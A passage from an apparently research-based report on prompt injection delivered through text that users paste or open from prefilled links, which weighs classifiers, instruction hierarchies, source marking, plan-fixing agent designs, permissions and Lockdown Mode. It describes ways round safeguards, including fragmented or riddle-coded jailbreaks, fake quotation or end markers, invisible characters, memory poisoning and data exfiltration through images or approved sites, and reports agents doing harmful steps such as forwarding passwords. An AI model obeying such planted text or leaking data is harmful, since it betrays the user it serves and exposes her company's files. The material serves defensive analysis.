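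Agents also rarely refuse when the harm appears only as they carry out the task. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave agents that operate a computer 300 tasks with entirely innocent instructions. In some, the danger was on the screen, such as a phishing site. In others, completing the task did the harm, for example when the agent had to forward a document containing passwords to an outsider. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in 73.0% of the tasks. Attacks succeeded much less often when the researchers reworded the instructions to be openly malicious.

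The 73.0% figure is a high estimate of how often a single run goes wrong, because Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it if any run went wrong. The share of individual runs that went wrong could be as low as 24%. The models refused mostly in the first few steps and rarely reconsidered later. When one model divided the work among others, each part looked harmless by itself, and the figure for Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose to 92.7%. Adding a safety warning to the system prompt gave only limited protection.

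Nobody in these tests pasted an attacker's text, and the models are about a year old, so the figures can't serve as estimates for Ana's case. Her case does resemble the tests, though, because in both the user has an innocent purpose and the harmful step looks like part of the job.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and forbidden in some field. (This is separate from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave.) A language model uses the list to write many example conversations, some harmful and some harmless, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these. If a new danger appears, the company can amend the list and generate more examples. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's prompt and another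 that checked the reply as the model wrote it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two ways round that version. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material and have the model reassemble it, so that the prompt classifier did not flag it. The attacker could also get the model to answer in riddles or code names, which seemed harmless when the reply classifier checked the answer without the prompt. Such tricks make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a hard science test without an attack, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better-designed one might lower the score less.

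The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt that produced it. It checks the prompt first and then each batch of words as the model writes. This was safer but used about 50% more compute than the older pair. To reduce that, they first added a smaller classifier that reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the larger one. The smaller classifier is allowed many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

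Another saving comes from reusing numbers that the main model has already computed. As it writes, the model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe turns these into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the activations at token $t$, and the probe learns $W$ and $b$ from labelled examples. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a run of consecutive tokens before applying $\sigma$, so that one odd word doesn't get a whole answer flagged. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already produces the activations. In the final system, a probe screens every exchange, and a probe and a separate classifier together classify the suspicious ones.

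The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per million queries | Computing cost (older pair = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 1 |
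| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 queries | 8.9 | About 1.5 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 5 in 569,000 queries | 8.8 | About 0.3 |
| Final system with probes | Lowest rate of the four | Lowest rate of the four | Under 0.04 |

The counts are so small that, if the first two systems had been equally weak, two or fewer of the 15 jailbreaks would have been against the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time by chance alone. The time testers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. They found four jailbreaks that got the older system to answer all eight questions, after 27 hours on average, and only one that did so on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

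In more than 1,700 hours of testing, testers found no jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. This is strong evidence, but it comes from Anthropic's own testing programme. Testers in the bounty programme also found no such jailbreak in the two-stage system without probes, but expert testers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

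The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a trial on real traffic. The 2025 version refused 0.38%. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so these figures are upper limits on the rate of false refusals. The 2025 version added 23% to the cost of running the model. Based on the savings in the table, the final system should add roughly 1%.

This is a serious obstacle for a direct attacker who wants help with a weapon, and it would be the same obstacle if he hid his question in a prompt for Ana to paste. But training a classifier on a list about weapons doesn't teach it to flag a payload meant to obtain supplier contracts. Anthropic could write a list that forbids emailing contracts to outside addresses, but the classifier would then block much of an accounts department's work.

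A classifier that looks for injected instructions has a similar difficulty. A command addressed to the assistant is suspicious in itself when it appears in a web page, but not when it appears in Ana's messages, which are supposed to contain commands.

### The instruction hierarchy and Ana's authority

When the content of instructions doesn't show which one the model should follow, the instruction hierarchy is meant to decide by their source. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and the model should favour the higher one when two conflict. OpenAI calls this the chain of command.

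Models have to learn the ranking through training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* describes IH-Challenge, a set of exercises that teach models to rank instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool. The exercises are deliberately simple so that a short program can check whether the model followed the right instruction. OpenAI's earlier training used other language models as judges, and they made errors. Models can also learn to reject harmless requests to be safe. An internal model trained on the new set improved most in conflicts between the developer and the user, and it also became better at ignoring hostile instructions in tool output.

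This helps against a direct attacker who wants to override the developer, and against the hostile invoice. But pasted and prefilled text reaches the model as part of Ana's message, so it has the same rank as her own words, and the model is trained to follow those unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids it. Better training makes the model apply this rule more consistently, which could even make it slightly more likely to follow the stranger's text.

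The hierarchy also does little when two instructions have the same rank. Ana may have told her assistant never to send contracts outside the company, but that rule and the payload she pastes a month later are both user-level instructions. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi's commentary on the latest edition. The model should check with the user if the new instruction merely contradicts the old one, but go ahead if it expressly sets the old one aside. An attacker who guesses that Ana has such a rule can add a sentence to the payload waiving it.

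The company can prevent this by putting the rule in the system prompt, where a pasted message can't waive it, but then Ana can't waive it either, even when a supplier's lawyer needs a copy. Some of OpenAI's own protections have the same weakness as Ana's rule. thezvi notes that the new edition moved the principle on controlling the side effects of the model's actions to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. A payload in the user's message can presumably override it too, though this may not be much of a change from what users could already do.

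Models don't reliably follow the ranking even when every passage is labelled correctly. According to Hackaday's *Chain-of-Thought Spoofing Targets Reasoning AI Models* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models rely more on how a passage is written than on the marker around it. Many models write out private reasoning in a recognisable style before they answer. A model could mistake a passage in that style for a conclusion it had already reached, which may be why such imitations worked in the 2025 red-teaming competition.

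### Quoted and shared text

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, had a rule that could in principle help Ana. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that edition, quotes the rule, which classed text in quotation marks or in data formats such as JSON as untrusted data in any message, along with attachments and tool output. The model had to treat instructions inside such text as information.

OpenAI announced the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* shows that the rule on quoted text was part of the chain of command, which thezvi found "fundamentally unchanged" in the new edition. The new edition also names manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk. But OpenAI has moved and reworded many passages, so an assessor who relies on the rule should check its current wording.

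As written in 2024, the rule depends on formatting that the attacker can influence. The attacker has no reason to put quotation marks around a prompt he posts on a forum, and if Ana pastes it without them, it looks like something she wrote. If she adds them herself, he may have put a closing quotation mark in the middle of the payload, so that the rest appears to be outside the quotation. Database programmers dealt with the same trick long ago by having software handle such characters, and a chat program could do this too, but Ana would still have to tell it that she was quoting.

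Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and similar material as information. It gives the example of a user who shares an email containing instructions. Claude should not follow those instructions directly, but should consider the fact that the email contains them when deciding how to do what the user wants.

That works for text that is recognisable as an email, with a sender, a greeting and someone else's signature, because the model then has good evidence that Ana didn't write it and that she wants something done with it. It works less well for a ready-made prompt, which is written as if a user were addressing an assistant. The only clue may then be a change of style after Ana's first sentence, and an attacker who knows this can write the whole message so that she doesn't need to add a sentence of her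 own. A prefilled link also removes that clue, because the attacker writes all the text in the field.

Neither company can simply tell its model to distrust anything that reads like a pasted prompt, because people often want the assistant to follow what they paste. The rules on quoted and shared text therefore protect Ana only when the model recognises that someone else wrote the words and that she doesn't mean to adopt them as her own.

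Another part of the new Spec may help Ana more. According to thezvi, the model should check first when it expects that a user would not endorse a request on reflection. This test doesn't depend on who wrote the text, and Ana would not endorse sending contracts to a stranger however the request got into her message. The model still has to notice that the recipient is a stranger and that the files matter, and it can't ask about every email without becoming a nuisance.

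Models also fall some way short of what the Spec asks. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Spec and describe bringing the models closer to it as continuing work. Ana's company could not learn from an overall score on such tests how often an agent with mailbox access spots somebody else's instructions.

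### Marking text by source

The program around the model can supply the missing information by labelling the text. In 2024, researchers at Microsoft described several ways to do this, which they called spotlighting. The simplest puts a marker before and after the untrusted text. Another inserts an unusual character between all the words. A third encodes the text in a form that a capable model can still read. In each case, the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. The researchers reported that the attack success rate fell from over 50% to under 2% in their experiments.

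An attacker can try to beat the simplest version by writing a false end marker in the text. Later designs make this harder. StruQ (2024) reserves special tokens as markers, deletes them from any untrusted text and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data part. ASIDE (2025) changes the numerical form of each token in the data, so the model receives the same word in one form in an instruction and in another in data. This is closer to a parameterized query in a database, but the model still has to learn to treat instructions and data differently, whereas a database enforces the separation.

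Marking was designed for text that a tool fetches, where the program knows which part came from outside. Against a direct attacker in an ordinary chat it has no role, because his text is the user's text, and an assistant that ignored it would be useless. (A translation service is an exception, since it can mark everything the user types as material to translate.) Marking could protect Ana, but only if the chat box kept information that it normally throws away:

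- Which characters she typed and which arrived by paste or link. The record has to survive editing, because she may change a few words of a long prompt.
- Where the text came from, if the program can find out. A web page can generally detect that a paste took place, but doesn't learn which site the text was copied from. With a prefilled link, the program knows that the text was in the address.
- Whether the text contained anything she couldn't see, such as invisible characters.
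- What she wants done with it. She may want the assistant to follow the text or only to read it.

The program would then have to pass this record to the model in a form that the pasted text can't imitate. Detecting the paste is easier. Claude's website, for example, already shows a long paste as a separate block.

The last item on the list is the hard one. If the assistant treated all pasted text as material to read, Ana's own saved prompts would stop working, and she would look for a way to turn the feature off. The interface could ask her each time whether to follow the pasted text, but the attacker would then add a line to his forum post telling readers to choose "follow". The question gives her one more chance to become suspicious, but it may not stop her, because she already believes the prompt is useful.

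Prefilled links are easier to deal with than pasted text, because few people would lose much if a link's text had less authority than what they type, at least for saving memories or using tools. A company could start with links and leave pasted text for later. Software outside the model could also use the record of where text came from to block certain actions, without relying on the model to follow a label.

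### What happens when testers adapt

Developers commonly test a new defence against a fixed set of attacks, most of which predate it and so were not designed to defeat it. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and keeps changing the attack until the defence fails.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used adapted attacks to test a dozen defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including filters, specially trained models and prompting methods such as spotlighting. Many of these defences had shown very low attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks got past most of them most of the time. Human attackers were particularly successful.

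The results show that a filter's published score is a poor guide for a company choosing one. They are weaker evidence of how often a pasted payload would succeed, because the testers could try many times and didn't have to write anything a person would want to paste.

The developers have mostly not disputed the general point. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It has tried to find new attacks before others do, using automated attackers such as GPT-Red, and to train its models against them. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust. They report how much time and how many queries testers needed. This is more informative than a success rate on old attacks, because a defence that makes a jailbreak take 100 hours can be worth having.

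The training seems to work on the attacks it covers. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect ones. If the figures are right, about one indirect attack in 35 still succeeded.

This kind of training is hard to extend to pasted text, because an automated attacker needs a rule for what counts as a success. In a direct test, the model fails if it breaks the developer's instructions, and in an indirect one, it fails if it obeys a command from a tool. In Ana's case, the model would fail by doing what the user's message asked. Penalising that would also train the model to disobey users who wrote the same request themselves, unless the training examples recorded which words the user had typed and which they had pasted.

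## Defences around the model: accounts, links, confirmations and permissions

A model can't tell a planted request from a genuine one with the same wording, but the software around the model can record which account sent a message, whether the text arrived in a link, and where a file is about to be sent. That software can also block an action regardless of what the model has written.

### Accounts

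A direct attacker needs an account, which the provider controls. The provider can ask for proof of identity, limit the number of messages and close the account if it finds abuse, as Anthropic did with the GTG-1002 group's accounts. A patient attacker can come back under another name, but if the provider closes each account after about 30 suspicious requests, he needs ten accounts to make 300, and ten verified identities are much harder to get than ten email addresses.

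These measures do very little when Ana pastes the prompt. She is who she claims to be, so identity checks don't stop her, and one message doesn't reach any rate limit. Banning her would lock out the victim and leave the attacker's forum post online. Suspending her session for an hour could still make sense while someone finds out where the contracts went.

However, the provider can compare accounts, which neither Ana nor her employer can do. A long prompt that 200 unrelated people submit in a week may just be popular, but it is probably an attack if their assistants then all contact the same unfamiliar server. In the earlier example, 200 people entered the prompt and 30 became victims. If the provider had recognised the payload and blocked it after the first 20 people, the expected number of victims would have been three. The provider could then remove false memories from the affected accounts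 and warn their owners. It might also find the account the attacker practised on, since his drafts would resemble the final version.

This depends on volume. A prompt written for one finance department may arrive only once, and a web page that alters copied text can give each visitor a different wording. A business customer's contract may also limit how far the provider can examine its staff's conversations, and then the customer has to search its own logs.

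### Where the text comes in

The simplest defence against a prefilled link is to put the prompt in the field and wait for the user to send it, as Claude Desktop now does. This helps less if the field shows only three lines of a 40-line prompt, because most users will read only those three. The page should therefore show the whole prompt, with a notice that it came from a link. The wait also has to apply to every part of the address that can reach the model. SearchLeak used a part meant for a search term, and CoSnitch used a second parameter that skipped the wait.

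Showing the user the prompt doesn't help if part of it is invisible, so the program should remove hidden characters before it displays the text. The user and the model then get the same words. The program can't delete every invisible character, because Persian spelling needs one of them and another joins the parts of many emoji. The characters that can spell out a hidden English sentence are also used in the emoji for the flags of Scotland and Wales. A filter can allow invisible characters in their normal places and delete the rest. This takes little work and barely affects users, but it doesn't help with text that Ana could see and didn't read.

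The assistant can also ask the user before it saves anything to memory. The program should show the exact sentence it is about to store and take the answer through a button, not through the conversation. Otherwise an attacker can make the model ask an innocent question and treat the user's "yes" as consent to something else, as in one of the memory attacks described earlier.

Asking for confirmation before saving a memory should work well against "Summarize with AI" buttons. A reader who wanted a summary and is asked whether to remember a company as a trusted source can see at once that something is odd. A stricter product could refuse to save memories from prefilled links. Few people would miss the feature, since they could still type the request themselves. Storing the date and origin of each memory would also make it possible to delete every memory that came from one bad link.

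### Microsoft's advice and its searches

Microsoft advises users to hover over a link to see where it leads and to treat links to AI assistants as cautiously as programs downloaded from the internet. It tells them not to paste prompts from untrusted sources, and to look for phrases such as "always" or "from now on" in any prompt they use. It also suggests checking the assistant's saved memories and clearing them from time to time. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users can view and delete individual memories or turn the feature off.

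Microsoft's advice about memories is the most useful, because users can easily recognise and delete a strange entry. Hovering over a link helps less, because the domain is genuine. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This may expose a planted memory, but an assistant that has stored a website as authoritative may cite that website.

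For security teams, Microsoft provides three searches to run in its Defender software. They cover links in email, links in Teams messages and links that users clicked, though the last needs a Microsoft feature called Safe Links. Each search looks for seven names in the link's domain, including "copilot", "chatgpt" and "claude". It then decodes the prompt and looks for any of seven words:

- remember
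- memory
- trusted
- authoritative
- future
- citation
- cite

These searches are quick to run and would probably find the marketing prompts that Microsoft collected, but they miss a good deal:

- **Other wording.** The search matches whole words, so it finds "remember" but not "remembering". It also misses "keep in mind" and any prompt in another language.
- **Other goals.** A link that steals mail doesn't need any of the seven words. Neither does a short prompt that sends the assistant to a web page for the rest of its instructions.
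- **Other products.** The list of names doesn't cover Atlassian's Rovo, for example.
- **Other routes.** A button on a web page doesn't appear in email or Teams, although Microsoft notes that a company can apply the same logic to its web traffic logs and browser histories. A pasted prompt doesn't involve a link at all.

The searches will also produce false alarms, since a harmless prompt about the future of accounting contains one of the search terms. A match shows that someone received or clicked a link, but not that the assistant saved anything. To find out whether it did, the company has to look at the user's memories.

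### Asking someone who may already be deceived

Many assistants ask the user to confirm a sensitive action. This does not stop a direct attacker, who will approve his own request. It can work well against the hostile invoice, because Ana asked for a summary of her mail and has no reason to approve an email to a stranger.

When a user has pasted the payload herself, whether a confirmation screen protects her depends on what it shows. If it shows only that the assistant is about to send an email, she will probably agree, because she expects the prompt to do several things she doesn't follow in detail. If it lists three contracts and an address outside the company, those details contradict her belief that the prompt only tidies up records.

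Confirmation questions also protect less when they are frequent. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. If Ana confirmed 40 actions a day, she would approve about 10,000 in a working year, and perhaps one of them would be hostile. If the assistant asked only about files going to new outside addresses, she might see 100 questions a year and read each one.

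Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, measured how often people notice that an AI agent has been compromised. They recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent users of AI with a university degree. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or planning a trip. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task. In the hiring task, for example, a hidden note in a CV changed the ranking of the candidates. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about attacks. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

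Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Attacks noticed |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start of the experiment | 8.6% |
| A small reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Even with the strongest warning, people missed three quarters of the attacks. The share who could explain what had happened was smaller still, at 2.7% in the first group and 17.2% in the third, though the paper calls these figures "identification" in one place and "perception" in another.

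Other numbers in the paper are also inconsistent. The text gives groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the tables give 183, 60 and 60. The abstract describes 8.6% as a share of participants, but the results fit a share of tasks. With three tasks per person and the tables' group sizes, people noticed 47, 36 and 45 attacks, which matches all three percentages and the overall rate of 14.1%. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed at least one attack. On the attack counts, the interrupting alert was clearly better than the notice at the start, but its lead over the small reminder could easily be chance.

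The alert helped more when people could easily check the agent's work. It raised the share of attacks noticed from 9.8% to 50% for a web search and from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter. The share rose only from 9.3% to 15% for email and from 7.9% to 15% for travel planning, two tasks in which participants had to compare many details to find the problem. But people who had missed an attack often trusted the system more after seeing reminders or alerts, because they took them as a sign that it was well protected.

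Nobody in the study had pasted an attacker's prompt, so the results don't show how Ana would respond. She might do worse, since she chose the prompt and expects it to help, or better, since a confirmation screen describes one action, while the participants had to find a fault in a finished piece of work. The study's alert also had an advantage over one in a real product, which would first have to detect which output was suspicious.

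Li and colleagues conclude that a useful warning should interrupt the user, make the risk easy to check and show where information came from. Ana's assistant should therefore show her the recipient's full address, whether anyone at the company has written to it before, and the name of every file. If the address appears in text that she pasted or that came from a link, the warning should include that passage. The program has to take these details from the tool call itself, because a model under the attacker's influence might describe the action misleadingly, for example as "completing the clean-up".

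### Designs that fix the plan in advance

Another way to protect the user is to decide what the assistant will do before it reads anything an outsider could have written. In Willison's design from 2023, a "privileged" model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads emails or web pages. A "quarantined" model reads those but has no tools. An ordinary program passes material between them under labels, so the privileged model can send the user a summary of an email without reading it.

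CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, builds on this. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe its main parts. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send the latest contract to a lawyer whose address is in yesterday's mail:

1. The privileged model reads only her request and writes a short program that finds the email, gets the address, finds the contract and sends it.
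2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the address.
3. The system labels the address as having come from an outsider's email.
4. Before the contract goes out, a policy checks the labels on the address and the file. It can then allow the action, block it or ask Ana.

If the email hides an instruction to forward every contract, the instruction has no effect because the program has no such step. The email could still supply the wrong address, which the labels are meant to catch. Willison's original design protected the plan but not the data used in it.

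Websites are harder, because an agent has to look at a page before it can plan what to click. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that hides the parts of a page that outsiders can write, such as reviews and comments, before the agent sees it. If the agent needs something from a hidden part, it asks a quarantined model, which can answer only with a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, so the answer has no room for an instruction. No prompt injection succeeded in the tests.

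The method relies on correct labels, preferably from the site's owner. Nikolić and colleagues report that a language model can also infer labels that agree closely with human ones. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) had less success with this in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, where inferred labels left 44.1% of the outsiders' free text uncovered in one test. Their own system, SA-CUA, covers the whole screen and reveals only what its rules identify as safe. To avoid asking the user repeatedly, it compares an untrusted value with what it expects based on trusted sources alone. For example, it could check a supplier's address against Ana's contacts.

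INTACT, the system described in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026), lets the model read outsiders' text but shows it one page element at a time, so a comment can affect only what the agent does with that comment. The agent also asks for consent before acting on third-party content. With INTACT, 12.8% of attacks got through the planning stage, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner. Those that got through could at most produce a consent request, so the outcome again depended on the user's answer.

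Agent-Sentry (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) learns from earlier runs what an agent normally does and where the details of each action come from, so it doesn't need a plan. It allows actions that fit the pattern and blocks those that clearly don't. For uncertain ones, it checks whether sensitive details, such as a recipient, are on a list of known values from trusted sources. If that doesn't settle it, another model compares the action with the user's request. Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded.

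*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) uses a simpler rule. The agent may change or send something only if the user's request states every detail that determines whom or what the action affects. No attack succeeded in 13,935 test runs.

All of these designs take the user's request as the thing to protect:

| Design | Assumption about the user | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | It "assumes that the user's initial message is benign", in the words of Tallam and Miller | 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% without it; about 2.8 times as many tokens |
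| Untrusted Content Masking | The agent acts to "complete user-specified tasks" | No loss of completed tasks on ten test websites; 1.05 to 1.84 times the price |
| SA-CUA | "The user tasks are benign" | 86.2% of tasks completed in one test, compared with 18.5% for a version of CaMeL |
| INTACT | The user is "trustworthy and uncompromised" | 3.7% of tasks disrupted |
| Agent-Sentry | The user is "trustworthy" | About 5% of legitimate runs blocked |
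| CapLite | Details "stated in the user's request" are the user's own | 18% of CaMeL's tokens |

The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. CaMeL's figures come from a comparison in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). The 77% applies to a benchmark of fairly predictable tasks. Sequeira and colleagues found that CaMeL completed no tasks on a newer benchmark where the agent can't foresee every step.

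### When the attacker wrote the request

If Ana pastes the stranger's prompt into an assistant protected by CaMeL, the privileged model reads all of it and writes a program that tidies up the supplier records, finds the contracts and sends them to the stranger. The program can use the stranger's address because CaMeL labels it as trusted, since it came from Ana's message. CaMeL's guarantee that untrusted data won't change the plan still holds, but it doesn't protect Ana because the plan follows the attacker's instructions.

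CaMeL might still protect the contracts, because its labels also record who may read a piece of data. If the company has marked the contracts as readable only by its own staff, the policy can block the email no matter who asked for it.

Untrusted Content Masking wouldn't affect the payload, because it covers web pages and the payload is in the task. CapLite's rule would let the payload through, since the request states whom to send the contracts to. Agent-Sentry has a better chance of stopping it. Sending files to a new address is unusual for a request to tidy up records, so the first check might block it. If that check is uncertain, the decision passes to the model that compares the action with Ana's request, because the new address isn't on the list, and her request asks for exactly that action.

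A formal definition of security can have the same blind spot. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent under attack with a reference agent that does the same task without any injection. The attacked agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent wouldn't also leak, so nobody has to specify separately what each task may reveal. But if the task itself includes sending contracts to a stranger, the reference agent sends them too, and the attacked agent counts as secure despite the theft.

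Some researchers acknowledge the gap. Narisetty and colleagues write that if someone tricks a user into pasting untrusted content, "the labels are wrong at the source". Willison warned in 2023 that his defence "isn't going to work at all" in that case. *APEX* (2026), another system that checks actions as the agent takes them, assumes "We trust the user task" and leaves gaps in the user's own authorisation to a separate safety policy. *AttriGuard* (2026) assumes that the attacker can't change what the user types, and describes a related case that it doesn't try to solve. If an honest user asks the agent to complete the to-do list in a file, anyone who can edit the file can give the agent orders with the user's authority.

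These designs still make the user-mediated route harder. Reprompt's link only had to tell Copilot to fetch further instructions from a server, but an agent that fixes its plan before reading anything from outside would not follow those instructions. The attacker would have to write the whole theft into the prompt, including the destination address, and Ana or a filter could find it there. The designs therefore work best with a text field that shows the full prompt.

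Tallam and Miller propose such a filter, which would check the reputation of links in the user's message, look for phrases that tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, and measure how improbable the text is. The last check might catch the unreadable prompts that Fu and colleagues generated, but a payload in ordinary business language would probably pass all three. Tallam and Miller report that the filter takes under five milliseconds in internal tests, but not how many attacks it catches.

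### Permissions that don't depend on the request

A rule protects Ana from text she pasted herself only if the rule comes from somewhere other than her message. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against a list of rules. In its usual set-up, a language model writes those rules to suit the user's task. If the task includes sending contracts to a stranger, the rules will probably allow it.

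Having a model write the rules has other drawbacks. Xu and colleagues tried it with 15 models, most of them small, and the rules let attacks through with 14 of them. Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent with a small model, and it cut the success rate of indirect attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to fool the rule-writing model did no better, at 2.6%. But the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues' results are preliminary, cover one weak model, and come from a security company that is building similar tools.

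An administrator can instead set the rules in advance. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that takes its permissions from a trusted policy. It installs them before the agent reads any untrusted content, and a program outside the model checks every action against them. If the policy for Ana's assistant didn't allow contracts to leave the company, the wording of a prompt couldn't change that.

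The most basic permission is access to files. In the invented test at Ana's company, nine people who could open supplier contracts submitted the prompt, and the assistant sent a contract in 40% of runs, for an expected 3.6 victims. Suppose only two of the nine need the assistant's help with contracts, and the company removes the assistant's access to them for the other seven. The expected number of victims falls to 0.8 without changing the model or what staff believe. The seven would have to open contracts themselves, which seems a minor inconvenience. File permissions work equally well against direct prompt attacks.

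For the two who do need the access, the company can separate reading from sending. The assistant might find and compare contracts but leave the email as a draft, or send files only to addresses already in the company's supplier database. The company can also limit how many files the assistant sends to outside addresses to, say, three a day, so that a single pasted prompt can't make it send out the whole folder.

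There will be exceptions, such as a new lawyer who needs a copy today. Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk and requiring multi-factor approval, such as a code from the user's phone, for those that can't be undone. That would stop someone using a stolen login, but it only confirms Ana's identity, and she is the person the attacker has deceived. Approval by a colleague would be more useful, because the colleague hasn't read the forum post and isn't expecting the prompt to do anything. But it takes two people's time, so the company would have to reserve it for rare cases.

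### Closing the ways out

An attacker who wants private data has to get it out of the system, and there are fewer ways to do that than ways to word a prompt. Willison advised in 2023 that an assistant with access to private data should not contact arbitrary web addresses, and should show links and images only from an approved list. Mistral took a simple version of this approach when it stopped Le Chat from displaying outside images, which worked without anyone having to recognise the payload.

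The approved sites must also be safe. SearchLeak got its data out through Bing, which was on the list. Willison describes another way round the list, in which the assistant encodes the private data and tells the victim to copy it into a box on another website in return for a funny picture. Because she sends the data herself, limits on the assistant's traffic don't apply.

OpenAI offers a ready-made set of such limits. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented Lockdown Mode in February as an optional setting for people at high risk, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. It makes no attempt to recognise hostile text. It switches off features through which data could leave:

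| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images in ordinary replies | Limited; ChatGPT may not display them or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Off |
| Memory | Unchanged |
| Files that the user uploads | Unchanged |
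| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | Unchanged |

These settings should make it much harder for a pasted payload like Samoilenko's to send a conversation out through an image. A "Summarize with AI" button could still plant a memory, because the attacker needs no data back. The settings would not affect a prompt that an employee runs in Codex, even though Anthropic's phishing exercise showed how much a programming agent can give away. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges that some risk of data theft remains through connected apps and newly discovered techniques.

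Apps are the main gap in Lockdown Mode for a company such as Ana's. On personal accounts, it blocks app actions that conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it leaves some apps on, and the administrator chooses which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing any action that writes or sends something unless the administrator is confident that an attacker can't see the result. This is a good test that would rule out both sending email to arbitrary addresses and letting an assistant write to a help-desk ticket that an outside customer can read, which is how the data leaked in the Atlassian demonstration.

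OpenAI has not published figures on how much less useful the mode makes ChatGPT, but the loss must vary widely between users. Someone who edits uploaded documents may hardly notice, while someone who relies on current web pages or deep research loses much of the product. Ana's company could measure its own loss by running a sample of its ordinary tasks with the mode on and off.

A user can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat by clicking a label beside the text field. An attacker could try to persuade her to do this by writing in his forum post that the prompt needs live web access. On a managed account, the company assigns the restrictions through a role, and only an administrator can remove a member from that role.
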